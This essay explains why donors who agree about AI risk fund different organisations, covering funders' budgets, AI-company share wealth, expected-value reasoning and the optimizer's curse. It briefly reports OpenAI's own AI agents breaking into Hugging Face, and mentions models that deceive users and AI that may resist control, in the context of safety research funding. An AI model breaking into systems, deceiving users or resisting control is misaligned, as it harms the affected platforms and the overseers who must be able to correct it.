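# Why donors who agree about AI risk fund different organisations

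## Who pays for work on AI risk and what they agree on

Philanthropy on AI risk is the money that individuals and foundations give to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It started with a few donors in the early 2000s and reached a little over half a billion dollars in 2025, most of it from people who made fortunes in technology. These donors broadly agree about the danger but fund different organisations, and some think other donors' grants have made matters worse.

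Three funders of work on AI risk, Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and Macroscopic Ventures, have priorities with little in common. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It funds Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has published a list of priorities that includes certificates for datacentres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, and some constructive projects such as AI for healthcare. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, prioritises the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation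 between advanced systems.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT. The grant divided people who all wanted less AI risk. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the history of these funders, recounts the argument. Critics hold that the money helped OpenAI succeed, which sped up AI progress and raised the risk. Defenders, including Moskovitz, answer that the grant barely changed the pace of AI, because OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that it may have bought some influence over how seriously the laboratory took safety.

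### The shared belief and its gaps

The donors think AI may soon exceed human ability at most intellectual work. They think such systems could escape human control, or that people could use them to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. They also think the world spends far too little on preventing either. Funders of what is usually called AI ethics instead prioritise harms that already exist, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, over catastrophes that may never happen.

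These donors also share a culture, which Campos and Schiff trace to transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond their present biological limits), the "rationalist" community around the blog LessWrong, and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how a given sum can do the most good. People from this background like explicit numbers and ask about a grant's counterfactual effect, meaning what changes because of the grant that would not have changed without it. If ten other teams are already pursuing a line of research, funding an eleventh may add very little, however good its papers are.

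Agreeing that AI is dangerous does not settle which organisation a donor should fund next. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Some people who share that view want to halt those companies' work. People who hold it can still disagree about how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe, whether progress will be gradual or sudden, and whether a safety-minded AI company lowers the danger or adds to it.

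Those disagreements are old. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of general AI, but the institute turned to the technology's dangers in 2005. Its staff came to think that making such a system safe was extremely difficult and that AI ability would at some point increase very quickly. From about 2015 a second group gained influence, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. They expected slower change and thought the technical problems were more tractable, so step-by-step research inside AI companies seemed worthwhile to them. Campos and Schiff trace many later quarrels about whom to fund to this split.

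Evidence has done little to settle the disagreement between funders. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can learn from past cases, and if no catastrophe comes, nobody can tell which grant prevented it. Funders of environmental work can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but funders of work on AI risk have to rely on indirect signs of progress, and which signs seem to matter depends on the theory they already hold. People running programmes can face the same doubt. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the rationalist community, closed one of its core programmes because its leaders could not tell whether it had done good or had helped to speed up AI. The chapter overstates the difficulty a little, since funders can check whether a law passed or whether a new method catches a model that deceives its users. But they cannot observe how far either result changed the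 odds of a catastrophe.

### What the money buys

Technical safety research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they don't. It includes interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, and tests of how a model behaves under pressure. Some of this work is close to daily practice. According to Stan, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI called in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Other work is theory far from practical use, pursued by at most a few dozen people in the world.

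Policy researchers study what the rules should be, for example on independent audits of AI companies or exports of advanced chips. Advocates try to persuade the public or lawmakers to adopt such rules. Both fields were small until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Open Philanthropy and others then quickly raised their grants for policy, and part of the movement took up public campaigning, including calls for a pause in AI development. The distinction between research and advocacy also matters in practice because charities in the United States face legal limits on lobbying. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, counts that as policy spending and not as charity.

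Donors also pay to bring newcomers into the field. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and the MATS programme pairs would-be researchers with experienced mentors for several months. Finally, donors fund shared infrastructure: online forums where researchers post results, conferences, offices and platforms for handling grants. Training and infrastructure are hard to value because their output is other people's work, so a donor who dislikes that work may consider a grant harmful even if others consider it a success.

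### Donors, funds and the people who choose

A donor is the person or foundation that provides the money, but someone else often chooses who receives it. Coefficient Giving employs about 70 people on AI risk, who find most grantees through their own research rather than waiting for applications. Longview Philanthropy, founded by Natalie Cargill in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors, who then make the gifts themselves, but it also runs its own funds.

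A fund collects money from one or more donors and gives it out under common rules. Its evaluators assess applicants and recommend grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its evaluators recommenders and uses software to combine their judgements, a method called the S-process. A regrantor has more freedom than an evaluator, receiving a budget of someone else's money and granting it as they see fit. Manifund, a platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, works with regrantors, publishes everything and can complete a grant in days.

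These arrangements suit different sizes of grant. Coefficient's published grants on AI risk in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's about $390,000 and Manifund's about $26,000. The arrangements also affect whose views guide the funding. For example, a donor with no firm view on AI policy in effect supports a pause by giving through a regrantor who favours one.

### The funders and their sums

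The table shows each funder's spending on AI risk alone, in US dollars. The 2026 figures are projections from the middle of that year, and "est." marks those estimated from partial information.

| Funder | Origin of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million (est.) |
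| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million (est.) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million (est.) |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million (est.) |
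| Manifund | Various donors | $6 million | $6 million (est.) |
| BlueDot Impact | Various donors | None | $4 million |

Two smaller funds publish too little to show exactly how much they give each year. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which tries to fill urgent gaps quickly, has raised $30 million over three years, or about $10 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, probably gives around $3 million a year.

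The estimates vary in quality. Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants it has made public, so the true sum may be higher. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and $250 million is a guess at how much will go to what it calls AI resilience, a category that also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a range of $20 million to $40 million. Some money is also counted twice, for instance when Coefficient supports an organisation that makes its own grants.

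Despite those faults, the table shows funding rising, from about $540 million in 2025 to nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk totalled $330 million by 2023, less than it published for 2025 alone. Coefficient's share falls from about three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, mostly because giving by Longview's clients and the OpenAI Foundation is growing faster. A refusal from Coefficient used to close off most of the field's money to an applicant, but that is becoming less true.

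### Money from AI company shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, its staff and the company have all promised stock to good causes, on very different terms.

The founders' promise is the largest and the least firm. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes points out that the company's filing with the US regulator describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the gifts or when. They cannot sell most of their stock for up to a year after the listing, though they may be able to sell some of it after about six months.

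About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by recent joiners. The news site TechCrunch put the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, at a share price of $95. Most employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, the money may not reach a working charity at once, because many people give through donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors tax relief immediately and set no deadline for passing the money on.

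The company's own contribution is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares, worth about $74 billion in late November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. It is unclear how much of this will go to AI risk. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund might, for example, help workers displaced by AI, and that most of the company's safety research will stay inside the company. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

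OpenAI should be the next to list. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion or more it wanted in September. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), a stake that would be worth around $325 billion at the new valuation.

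Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if both companies list. That figure covers all causes, so work on AI risk will have to compete for the money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for the world's poor and for wild animals already preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff. But if even 1% of the staff pledges and their match went to AI risk in a single year, it would be about $760 million, more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

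The people who will direct this money are mostly new to giving at this scale. Until now, a few foundations with professional staff made most of the decisions, and they could disagree for years while each kept funding its own list of organisations. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and those who want to give to work on AI risk will have to choose among organisations whose backers contradict one another, or leave the choice to an adviser or fund that has already taken a position. Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in what follows.

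Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Campos and Schiff, writing before the listing, already saw a potential conflict of interest in these funders' close ties to the industry, which might make them reluctant to support work that AI companies would find hostile. They also report that the field is divided over Anthropic. Some think it takes the risks more seriously than its rivals do, and others count it among the main causes of the AI race. An Anthropic employee deciding whether to fund a campaign for a pause has to take a view on that question while holding a personal fortune in the company's stock.

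## How different estimates turn one shared worry into different grants

Two donors can fear the same catastrophe, reason in the same way and still fund different organisations, because the size of the danger is only one of the numbers that decide what a grant is worth. Many donors in this field compare grants by expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For a grant that aims to reduce AI risk, the calculation has four parts:

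value of the grant = *P* × *s* × *r* − *h*

Here *P* is the probability of a catastrophe without the grant, *s* is the chance that the organisation succeeds, and *r* is the share of the risk that its success would remove. The last term, *h*, is the grant's expected harm, which is the damage it might do multiplied by the chance of that damage.

Suppose a donor puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and gives a research group a 50% chance of removing 0.2% of that risk. Multiplying the three gives 0.02%, so the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19.98%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that change saves 1.6 million lives in expectation.

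### Why agreeing about the danger does not pick a grantee

A donor who puts the risk at 0.1% would estimate that the same grant saves 8,000 lives, two hundred times fewer. That gap could easily decide whether someone gives to this cause or buys malaria nets. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation that compares charitable causes, built a related effect into the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund. Under a worldview in which a near-term AI catastrophe has a 10% probability, the model takes 10% off the score of every fund outside AI risk, since the catastrophe could undo those funds' work. This adjustment moves money from hen welfare and malaria nets towards AI safety, but has no bearing on whether a laboratory or a campaign should get it.

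Within AI risk, *P* multiplies the value of every grant. A donor whose estimate of *P* rises from 10% to 50% should therefore think every grant five times as valuable, but still rank the grants in the same order. This means a donor can compare organisations without using *P*, by the share of the risk each would remove in expectation, which is *s* × *r*.

In the invented example below, two donors agree on what a research group and an advocacy group would each achieve if they succeeded, and disagree only about how likely each is to succeed.

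| | Research group | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed by success | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Donor 1's chance of success | 50% | 10% |
| Donor 1's expected share removed | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Donor 2's chance of success | 20% | 20% |
| Donor 2's expected share removed | 0.04% | 0.10% |

Donor 1 thinks research is twice as good as advocacy, and Donor 2 thinks advocacy is two and a half times as good as research. Neither view is extreme. They would fund different groups whether they both put the risk at 5% or both put it at 90%.

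When donors also consider the harm a grant might do, one may oppose a grant that another favours, rather than just prefer a different one. Suppose Donor 2 also sees a 10% chance that the research helps AI companies build more powerful systems sooner, raising the risk by 0.5% of its size. The expected harm is 0.05%, more than the 0.04% benefit, so Donor 2 now believes that Donor 1's favourite grant makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. The argument over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI has the same form, with each side estimating *h* differently.

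### When the level of risk does change the ranking

The cancellation fails when *P* and *s* are linked. People who put the risk very high often do so because they think nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, and the same belief lowers their estimate of a research group's chance of success.

Suppose making AI safe will turn out to be either fairly easy or very hard. In the easy case, the risk is 10% and the research group has a 50% chance of success. In the hard case, the risk is 80% and the group's chance falls to 5%. The advocacy group has a 10% chance in both cases, and each group's success would remove the same share of the risk as before. A donor who is sure of the easy case should fund research, which would remove an expected 0.10% of the risk, compared with 0.05% for advocacy. A donor who is sure of the hard case should fund advocacy, which would remove an expected 0.05% of the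 risk, compared with 0.01% for research.

A donor who thinks the two cases equally likely needs to work out each grant's effect in each case before averaging. Calculated this way, research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.009 percentage points and advocacy lowers it by 0.0225, two and a half times as much. Averaging the chances of success first gives research a narrow lead, 0.055% to 0.05%, but leaves out the fact that most of the danger lies in the hard case, where research rarely works. Work that still has a chance when things are going badly therefore deserves extra weight.

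*P* also matters when a grant could do harm unrelated to catastrophe. A successful campaign to slow AI down might delay new medicines, and that loss is the same size whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Suppose Donor 2 thinks the expected loss is as bad as a 0.005-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe. At a risk of 20%, the advocacy group is still worth 0.015 points after subtracting this loss, compared with 0.008 for research. At a risk of 5%, the advocacy group is worth nothing, compared with 0.002 for research.

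Two donors with the same *P* may expect the dangerous system at different times. A ten-year research programme is unlikely to succeed if that system arrives in three years.

### From a ranking to a split

How much a difference in ranking affects the grants depends on how much good each extra dollar does as an organisation receives more money. If returns are constant, the millionth dollar does as much good as the first, so Donor 1 should put all of their $2.1 million into research, and Donor 2 should put the same sum into advocacy. They would have no grantee in common, although they agree on half the numbers in the table.

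Diminishing returns bring the two donors' grants closer together. Returns are commonly assumed to be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of an organisation's budget adds the same amount of good. The marginal value of a dollar is then the organisation's score divided by the money it already has. A donor should keep giving to whichever group has the higher marginal value until the two values are equal, which happens when the budgets are in the same ratio as the scores. Donor 1's scores are 0.10 for research and 0.05 for advocacy, so research gets two thirds ($1.4 million) and advocacy one third ($0.7 million). Donor 2's are 0.04 and 0.10, so research gets two sevenths ($0.6 million) and advocacy five sevenths ($1.5 million). Both donors now fund both groups. This assumes that nobody else funds either group, and what other donors would have funded can change the answer completely.

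In *Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that logarithmic returns are a good rule of thumb for any field made up of many dissimilar problems, including research and lobbying for a range of policies. People tend to solve the cheap problems first, so each further success costs more. One piece of evidence is that the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while spending on finding them has grown exponentially.

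The rule is weaker for work on AI risk than for medicine. Cotton-Barratt expected it to break down at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher. He cited a study in which the number of first-rate researchers in young fields grew with the square root of the total. The rule also describes whole fields and may not fit a single organisation. A new group, for example, may achieve nothing until it can pay for a minimum team.

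If returns grow with the square root of spending, the best split is proportional to the squares of the scores. Donor 1 then gives 80% to research, and Donor 2 gives 86% to advocacy. So without changing their opinions of the organisations, the two donors could divide their money fairly evenly or give most of it to one side, depending on how fast they think returns fall.

Some funders already work roughly this way. For its Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities estimates how much good each fund would do with its next dollar and how fast that amount falls as the fund receives more. Its model then allocates the budget in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score after each step. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, and it says in *Custom grant portfolios* that its recommendations to each partner depend on where that partner's marginal funding can do the most good. An adviser with one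 set of opinions may therefore recommend different organisations to two clients because the first client has already filled the best funding gap.

### How small disagreements multiply

Using two numbers per organisation is a simplification, because the chance of success depends on several things. For a research group, these could include whether it will find a method that works, whether AI companies will adopt the method and whether it will still work on more powerful systems. A donor who estimates these three chances separately then multiplies them by the share of the risk that success would remove, making four factors in total.

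Suppose two donors typically differ by a factor of two on each of the four factors, and that their disagreements are independent. Their estimates of an organisation's overall value will typically differ by a factor of 4, rather than 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, because one donor will usually be higher on some factors and lower on others. The exponent grows with the square root of the number of factors, so four factors give a gap of 2^√4 = 4. To rank two organisations, a donor needs the ratio of their values, which depends on eight factors, so the typical gap rises to 2^√8, or about 7.

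A gap of that size easily reverses a ranking. If Donor 1 thinks one group is twice as good as a second, and Donor 2's estimates of such ratios scatter around Donor 1's by a factor of 7, Donor 2 will prefer the second group more than a third of the time.

Real donors may be further apart than this, because their disagreements are rarely independent. Someone who thinks AI is very hard to make safe will give research lower scores on several factors at once. If the disagreements on all four factors go in the same direction, the gap on a single organisation reaches 16. General pessimism divides donors less, because it lowers every organisation's score similarly.

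In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) estimated how much GovAI, an Oxford group that studied the politics of AI, reduced the risk of catastrophe. Sempere assumed a 12% chance that general AI would arrive before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it would arrive in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it in that case. Sempere also assumed that GovAI's influence would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these numbers gives a 0.16% cut in risk, but Sempere's answer was 0.081%, which requires also multiplying by the original 50%. Sempere reported 0.52% after replacing the numbers with ranges, but the ranges give an average of about 0.05%, so the reported figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

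The slips matter less than the weakest input, the rise of five percentage points, which rested mostly on Allan Dafoe of GovAI having taken a senior post at DeepMind. Sempere could imagine a better estimate falling anywhere from below half a point to above five points, so this input alone could change the result tenfold.

The main experiment found that one person's estimates of the same grant also often disagreed. Six researchers who knew the field valued the nine large grants that Open Philanthropy made on AI safety in 2018. Most of them used two methods, comparing grants in pairs and measuring each against a reference, such as a year of Paul Christiano's work. In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, although each range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Many of the researchers put most of the total value on a single grant, so a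 mistake about which one could mean missing most of the value.

Their estimates moved closer after an hour's discussion, and their final ranges mostly overlapped. But wide ranges overlap easily, and one person's range for the Oxford grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere took the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and allowed that social pressure might explain some of it. If one person's answer depends this much on how the question is asked, part of the disagreement between donors is noise that none of them would defend.

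### Long shots and the wish to make a difference

Expected value ignores how risky a grant is. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended ignoring risk in *Hits-based giving* (2016), an influential essay on the organisation's approach. He wrote that it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. The essay treats two imaginary grants of $1 million as equally good: one that certainly prevents 500 deaths, and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Its models are venture capital, where a few successes pay for many failures, and gifts such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution.

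A funder who thinks this way relies heavily on an estimate of *r*, the value of success, which is hard to check when most of the grants are expected to fail. Karnofsky suggested judging a project by its best plausible case and using its worst plausible case to decide how cautious to be. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise among many people is unlikely to produce an extraordinary bet. He preferred that individuals back ideas that excite them rather than wait for everyone to agree. Disagreement between funders is close to a goal of this method, since each backs ideas whose promise the others miss. Outsiders will often find these choices overconfident.

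Karnofsky conceded that such a funder runs a real risk of overconfidence. His historical examples are also a selection of famous successes, although he replied that he had not picked them from a very large field. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it.

Many donors dislike long shots, and that alone can lead two people who agree on every probability to fund different groups. Suppose research has a 50% chance of success and advocacy 10%, as Donor 1 believes, but successful advocacy would remove 1.5% of the risk. Advocacy now has the higher expected value, 0.15% compared with 0.10% for research, but it also has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A donor who values each gain at its square root, one standard way to represent risk aversion, would still choose research.

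Risk aversion can also lead donors out of the field altogether. In 2024 Rethink Priorities released Portfolio Builder, a tool that divides a budget between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophes. It assumes that a grant can succeed, have no effect or do harm. In an example with optimistic settings for health and animals and pessimistic odds for preventing catastrophe, the tool put the whole budget into preventing catastrophe when it considered only expected value. With a modest aversion to making no difference, it put the whole budget into the other two causes.

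*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) questions whether this aversion is really a form of altruism. It describes a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. Giving to both cuts the chance that the whole donation does no good to 25%, but it also moves money away from the charity with the higher expected value. Splitting the donation protects the donor against having personally achieved nothing, which is different from making the world safer.

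Greaves and colleagues' clearest case has two donors, each choosing between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and the two donors' risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors choose the risky project, four people live and there is no harm. If each donor wants to be sure of making a difference, they may both choose the safe project, which also saves four lives in total but does the harm twice. Greaves and colleagues do not call this preference for certainty immoral, but they conclude that pure concern for others could not produce it.

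The argument is persuasive for donors who fund work on AI risk, because there are many of them and they want the same outcome. A donor can accept a 90% chance of personal failure more easily if others are backing different ideas. But this provides limited safety, because bets on AI are not neatly opposed like those in the example. Two research groups that rely on the same theory of how AI works may well fail together. Disliking bad outcomes for the world is also different from disliking personal failure, and it may well be a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe.

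### Why the favourite will probably disappoint

Even a careful, unbiased donor should expect the top-ranked grant to be worse than it looks, because every estimate contains some error and a grant is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

If three organisations are all worth zero, and a donor's estimates are right on average but typically miss by one unit, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected a mistake in their simulations and found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. When the true values are one unit apart, the donor picks the best organisation 73% of the time, but the chosen organisation is still worth 0.54 less than estimated, on average. At two units apart, the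 donor picks the best one 92% of the time and the average shortfall drops to 0.21. The overestimate grows with the number of options, reaching about two units when there are thirty equally good ones.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse inflates the estimate, but the decision may still be sound. This holds when a donor knows about equally much about every option, because correcting for the curse then shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion and leaves the same one on top, but it doesn't hold when some options are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, a February 2026 blog post, titotal simulated an evaluator choosing among 15 well-evidenced charities and 15 speculative ones. The speculative ones were no better on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity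 came first 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and picking the best-looking of the well-evidenced charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one expected before looking at the evidence. The weight on the new estimate is 1 / (1 + *k*²), where *k* is the typical error divided by the typical true difference between organisations. In titotal's simulation this weight is 0.8 for the well-evidenced charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity has to look four times as good to rank equally after the adjustment.

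Because of the curse, Donor 1 probably overrates the research group and Donor 2 probably overrates the advocacy group, so some of the gap between their estimates is probably luck. Suppose that before assessing either group, both donors expected a typical grant to remove 0.05% of the risk. If they think their errors are about as large as the real differences between grants, they should give that figure and their own estimates equal weight. Donor 1's scores become 0.075% for research and 0.05% for advocacy, and Donor 2's become 0.045% and 0.075%. With logarithmic returns, Donor 1 now gives 60% to research, down from 67%, and Donor 2 gives 38%, up from 29%. They still rank the groups in opposite orders, but their grants are more alike.

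The correction is easier to write down than to apply, because a donor needs to know how large the errors usually are. That takes a record of past estimates and their outcomes, and no such record exists for the outcome that matters in AI risk. Donors can also disagree about which work is speculative. One may trust laboratory results and heavily discount any claim about changing a law, while another may discount laboratory results because people can at least see whether a law passes.

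## The case for research and established institutions

Most of the money for work on AI risk goes to researchers, policy experts and training programmes, mainly through foundations with professional staff. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The case for this pattern is that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI safe, so the world is short of knowledge and of people who can produce it, and a donor should pay for those first.

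In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen sort Coefficient's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do, which requires public data on the industry and tests for dangerous abilities. Safeguards are technical methods and policies that make a disaster less likely. Capacity means trained people and organisations for them to work in. They think donors should fund this work because companies have fairly weak commercial reasons to invest in safety.

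### Why knowledge might come first

A law requiring companies to prove their models safe is of little use until someone has worked out what counts as proof. Open Philanthropy wrote in a call for policy research that even promising policies "typically need more development and debate". Caleb Watney, whom Coefficient hired in 2026 to run its American AI policy work, wants philanthropy to keep "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" for when politicians need them (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

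Donors may also be unsure whether a policy would help. In a 2020 post that Berger and Oehlsen quote, their colleague Luke Muehlhauser could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk, or raise it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. A donor with that doubt should fund research before funding a campaign. But the doubt has since narrowed, and Berger and Oehlsen now count SB 53, a California measure to make large AI developers adopt certain safety practices, among the policy work they find valuable.

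Research may also be useful whichever view of AI turns out to be right. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger describes supporting work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". Coefficient has funded both a group that found AI models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens and another that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. Funders with different priorities also sometimes back the same researchers. Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

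This argument is weaker if making AI safe is very hard. In the earlier example, a donor who thought the easy and hard cases equally likely did better by funding advocacy, because research rarely worked in the hard case, where most of the danger was.

Research can also help by showing that nobody has a solution, which that comparison leaves out. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, says it hopes either to make progress on alignment (making an AI's aims match what people intend) or to find evidence of why it is hard. The research group in the example would match the advocacy group if, in the hard case, it had a further 17% chance of producing a warning that removed as much risk as a solution. That is a lot to expect of one group, and a warning helps only if companies or governments act on it.

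### Trained people and careful funders

Training appeals to donors because a grant may keep producing work long after the money has run out. Coefficient's favourite example is MATS. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students around Stanford. Its first official cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient also supports BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

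The 80% figure probably overstates what MATS adds. The programme accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and the people it accepts might well have found safety jobs anyway. Working in the field also doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Still, the first grant was small enough to look good even if MATS changed only a few careers.

The case for professional foundations is that choosing well takes time and knowledge most donors lack. In 2025 Longview received $1.5 million for its public Emerging Challenges Fund from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. A donor giving $690 can't sensibly spend a week studying an organisation's budget, its record and whether someone else would have funded it. Longview's staff do this once for all the donors and can make urgent grants within days. The fund's six grants that year went to both research and policy, including discussions between the United States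 and China on AI and arms control.

Professional staff can still miss opportunities. Coefficient Giving admitted it was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. It was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. Coefficient then more than tripled its technical grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

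### The grants of 2026

Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026. The table lists four large grants it has described, starting with its largest ever for AI safety.

| Recipient | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Theory and experiments on alignment | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Methods for controlling AI that may resist control | More than $70 million over two years |
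| Epoch AI | Public data on AI progress | $68 million over three years |
| Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute | Drawing leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million to start |

Grants of this size need organisations that can spend the money well, and the field has few of them. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. It also wants them to be ready if the new AI fortunes lead to many more donations. EA Funds expects more money to come, so it is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff to help the field absorb it.

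In September 2026 Coefficient launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders. Its organisers compare AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. They say AI has "critical, basic problems that no one owns". They are looking for people willing to start organisations that no market would pay for, and they offer a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient thinks many good candidates now work at AI companies.

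Tailwind's organisers also write that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". If so, giving an existing research group more money may do little, because the group cannot find good people to hire. More money can still help if it attracts people from outside the field. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. If it mostly hires from other safety groups, the $160 million will move researchers between groups more than it increases their number.

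The speed of these grants is some evidence against the argument that professional foundations are careful. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and Coefficient approved Tsimerman's in 12 days. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. With about 70 people working on AI risk, the $1 billion expected for 2026 comes to roughly $14 million each. Coefficient says it wants to act fast because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which is a reasonable ground for accepting more mistakes. It also has ways to limit what those mistakes cost. For example, $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, so if it fails to grow, the cost should be closer to $108 million.

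### Whether research subsidises AI companies

Critics object that safety research helps the companies that create the danger. A model that follows instructions, makes fewer things up and resists misuse is safer but also easier to sell, and higher sales pay for the next, more powerful model. Berger and Oehlsen accept much of this premise, writing that safety can make a technology more useful and win public acceptance for it, but they count both effects as benefits. A donor who thinks AI is already moving too fast would count them as part of the grant's expected harm.

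Donors may also be paying for work that companies would have funded themselves. Suppose donors give $10 million to a safety research project that a company would otherwise have spent $6 million on. The donation adds $4 million of safety research and frees $6 million for the company to spend on anything, including a more powerful model.

The money saved matters little to the companies now. All the giving projected for 2026, nearly $1.8 billion, is well under 1% of what either OpenAI or Anthropic is worth. The boost to products could be worth much more than the grant that paid for it, because a cheap method can have a big effect if it fixes the fault that was keeping customers away.

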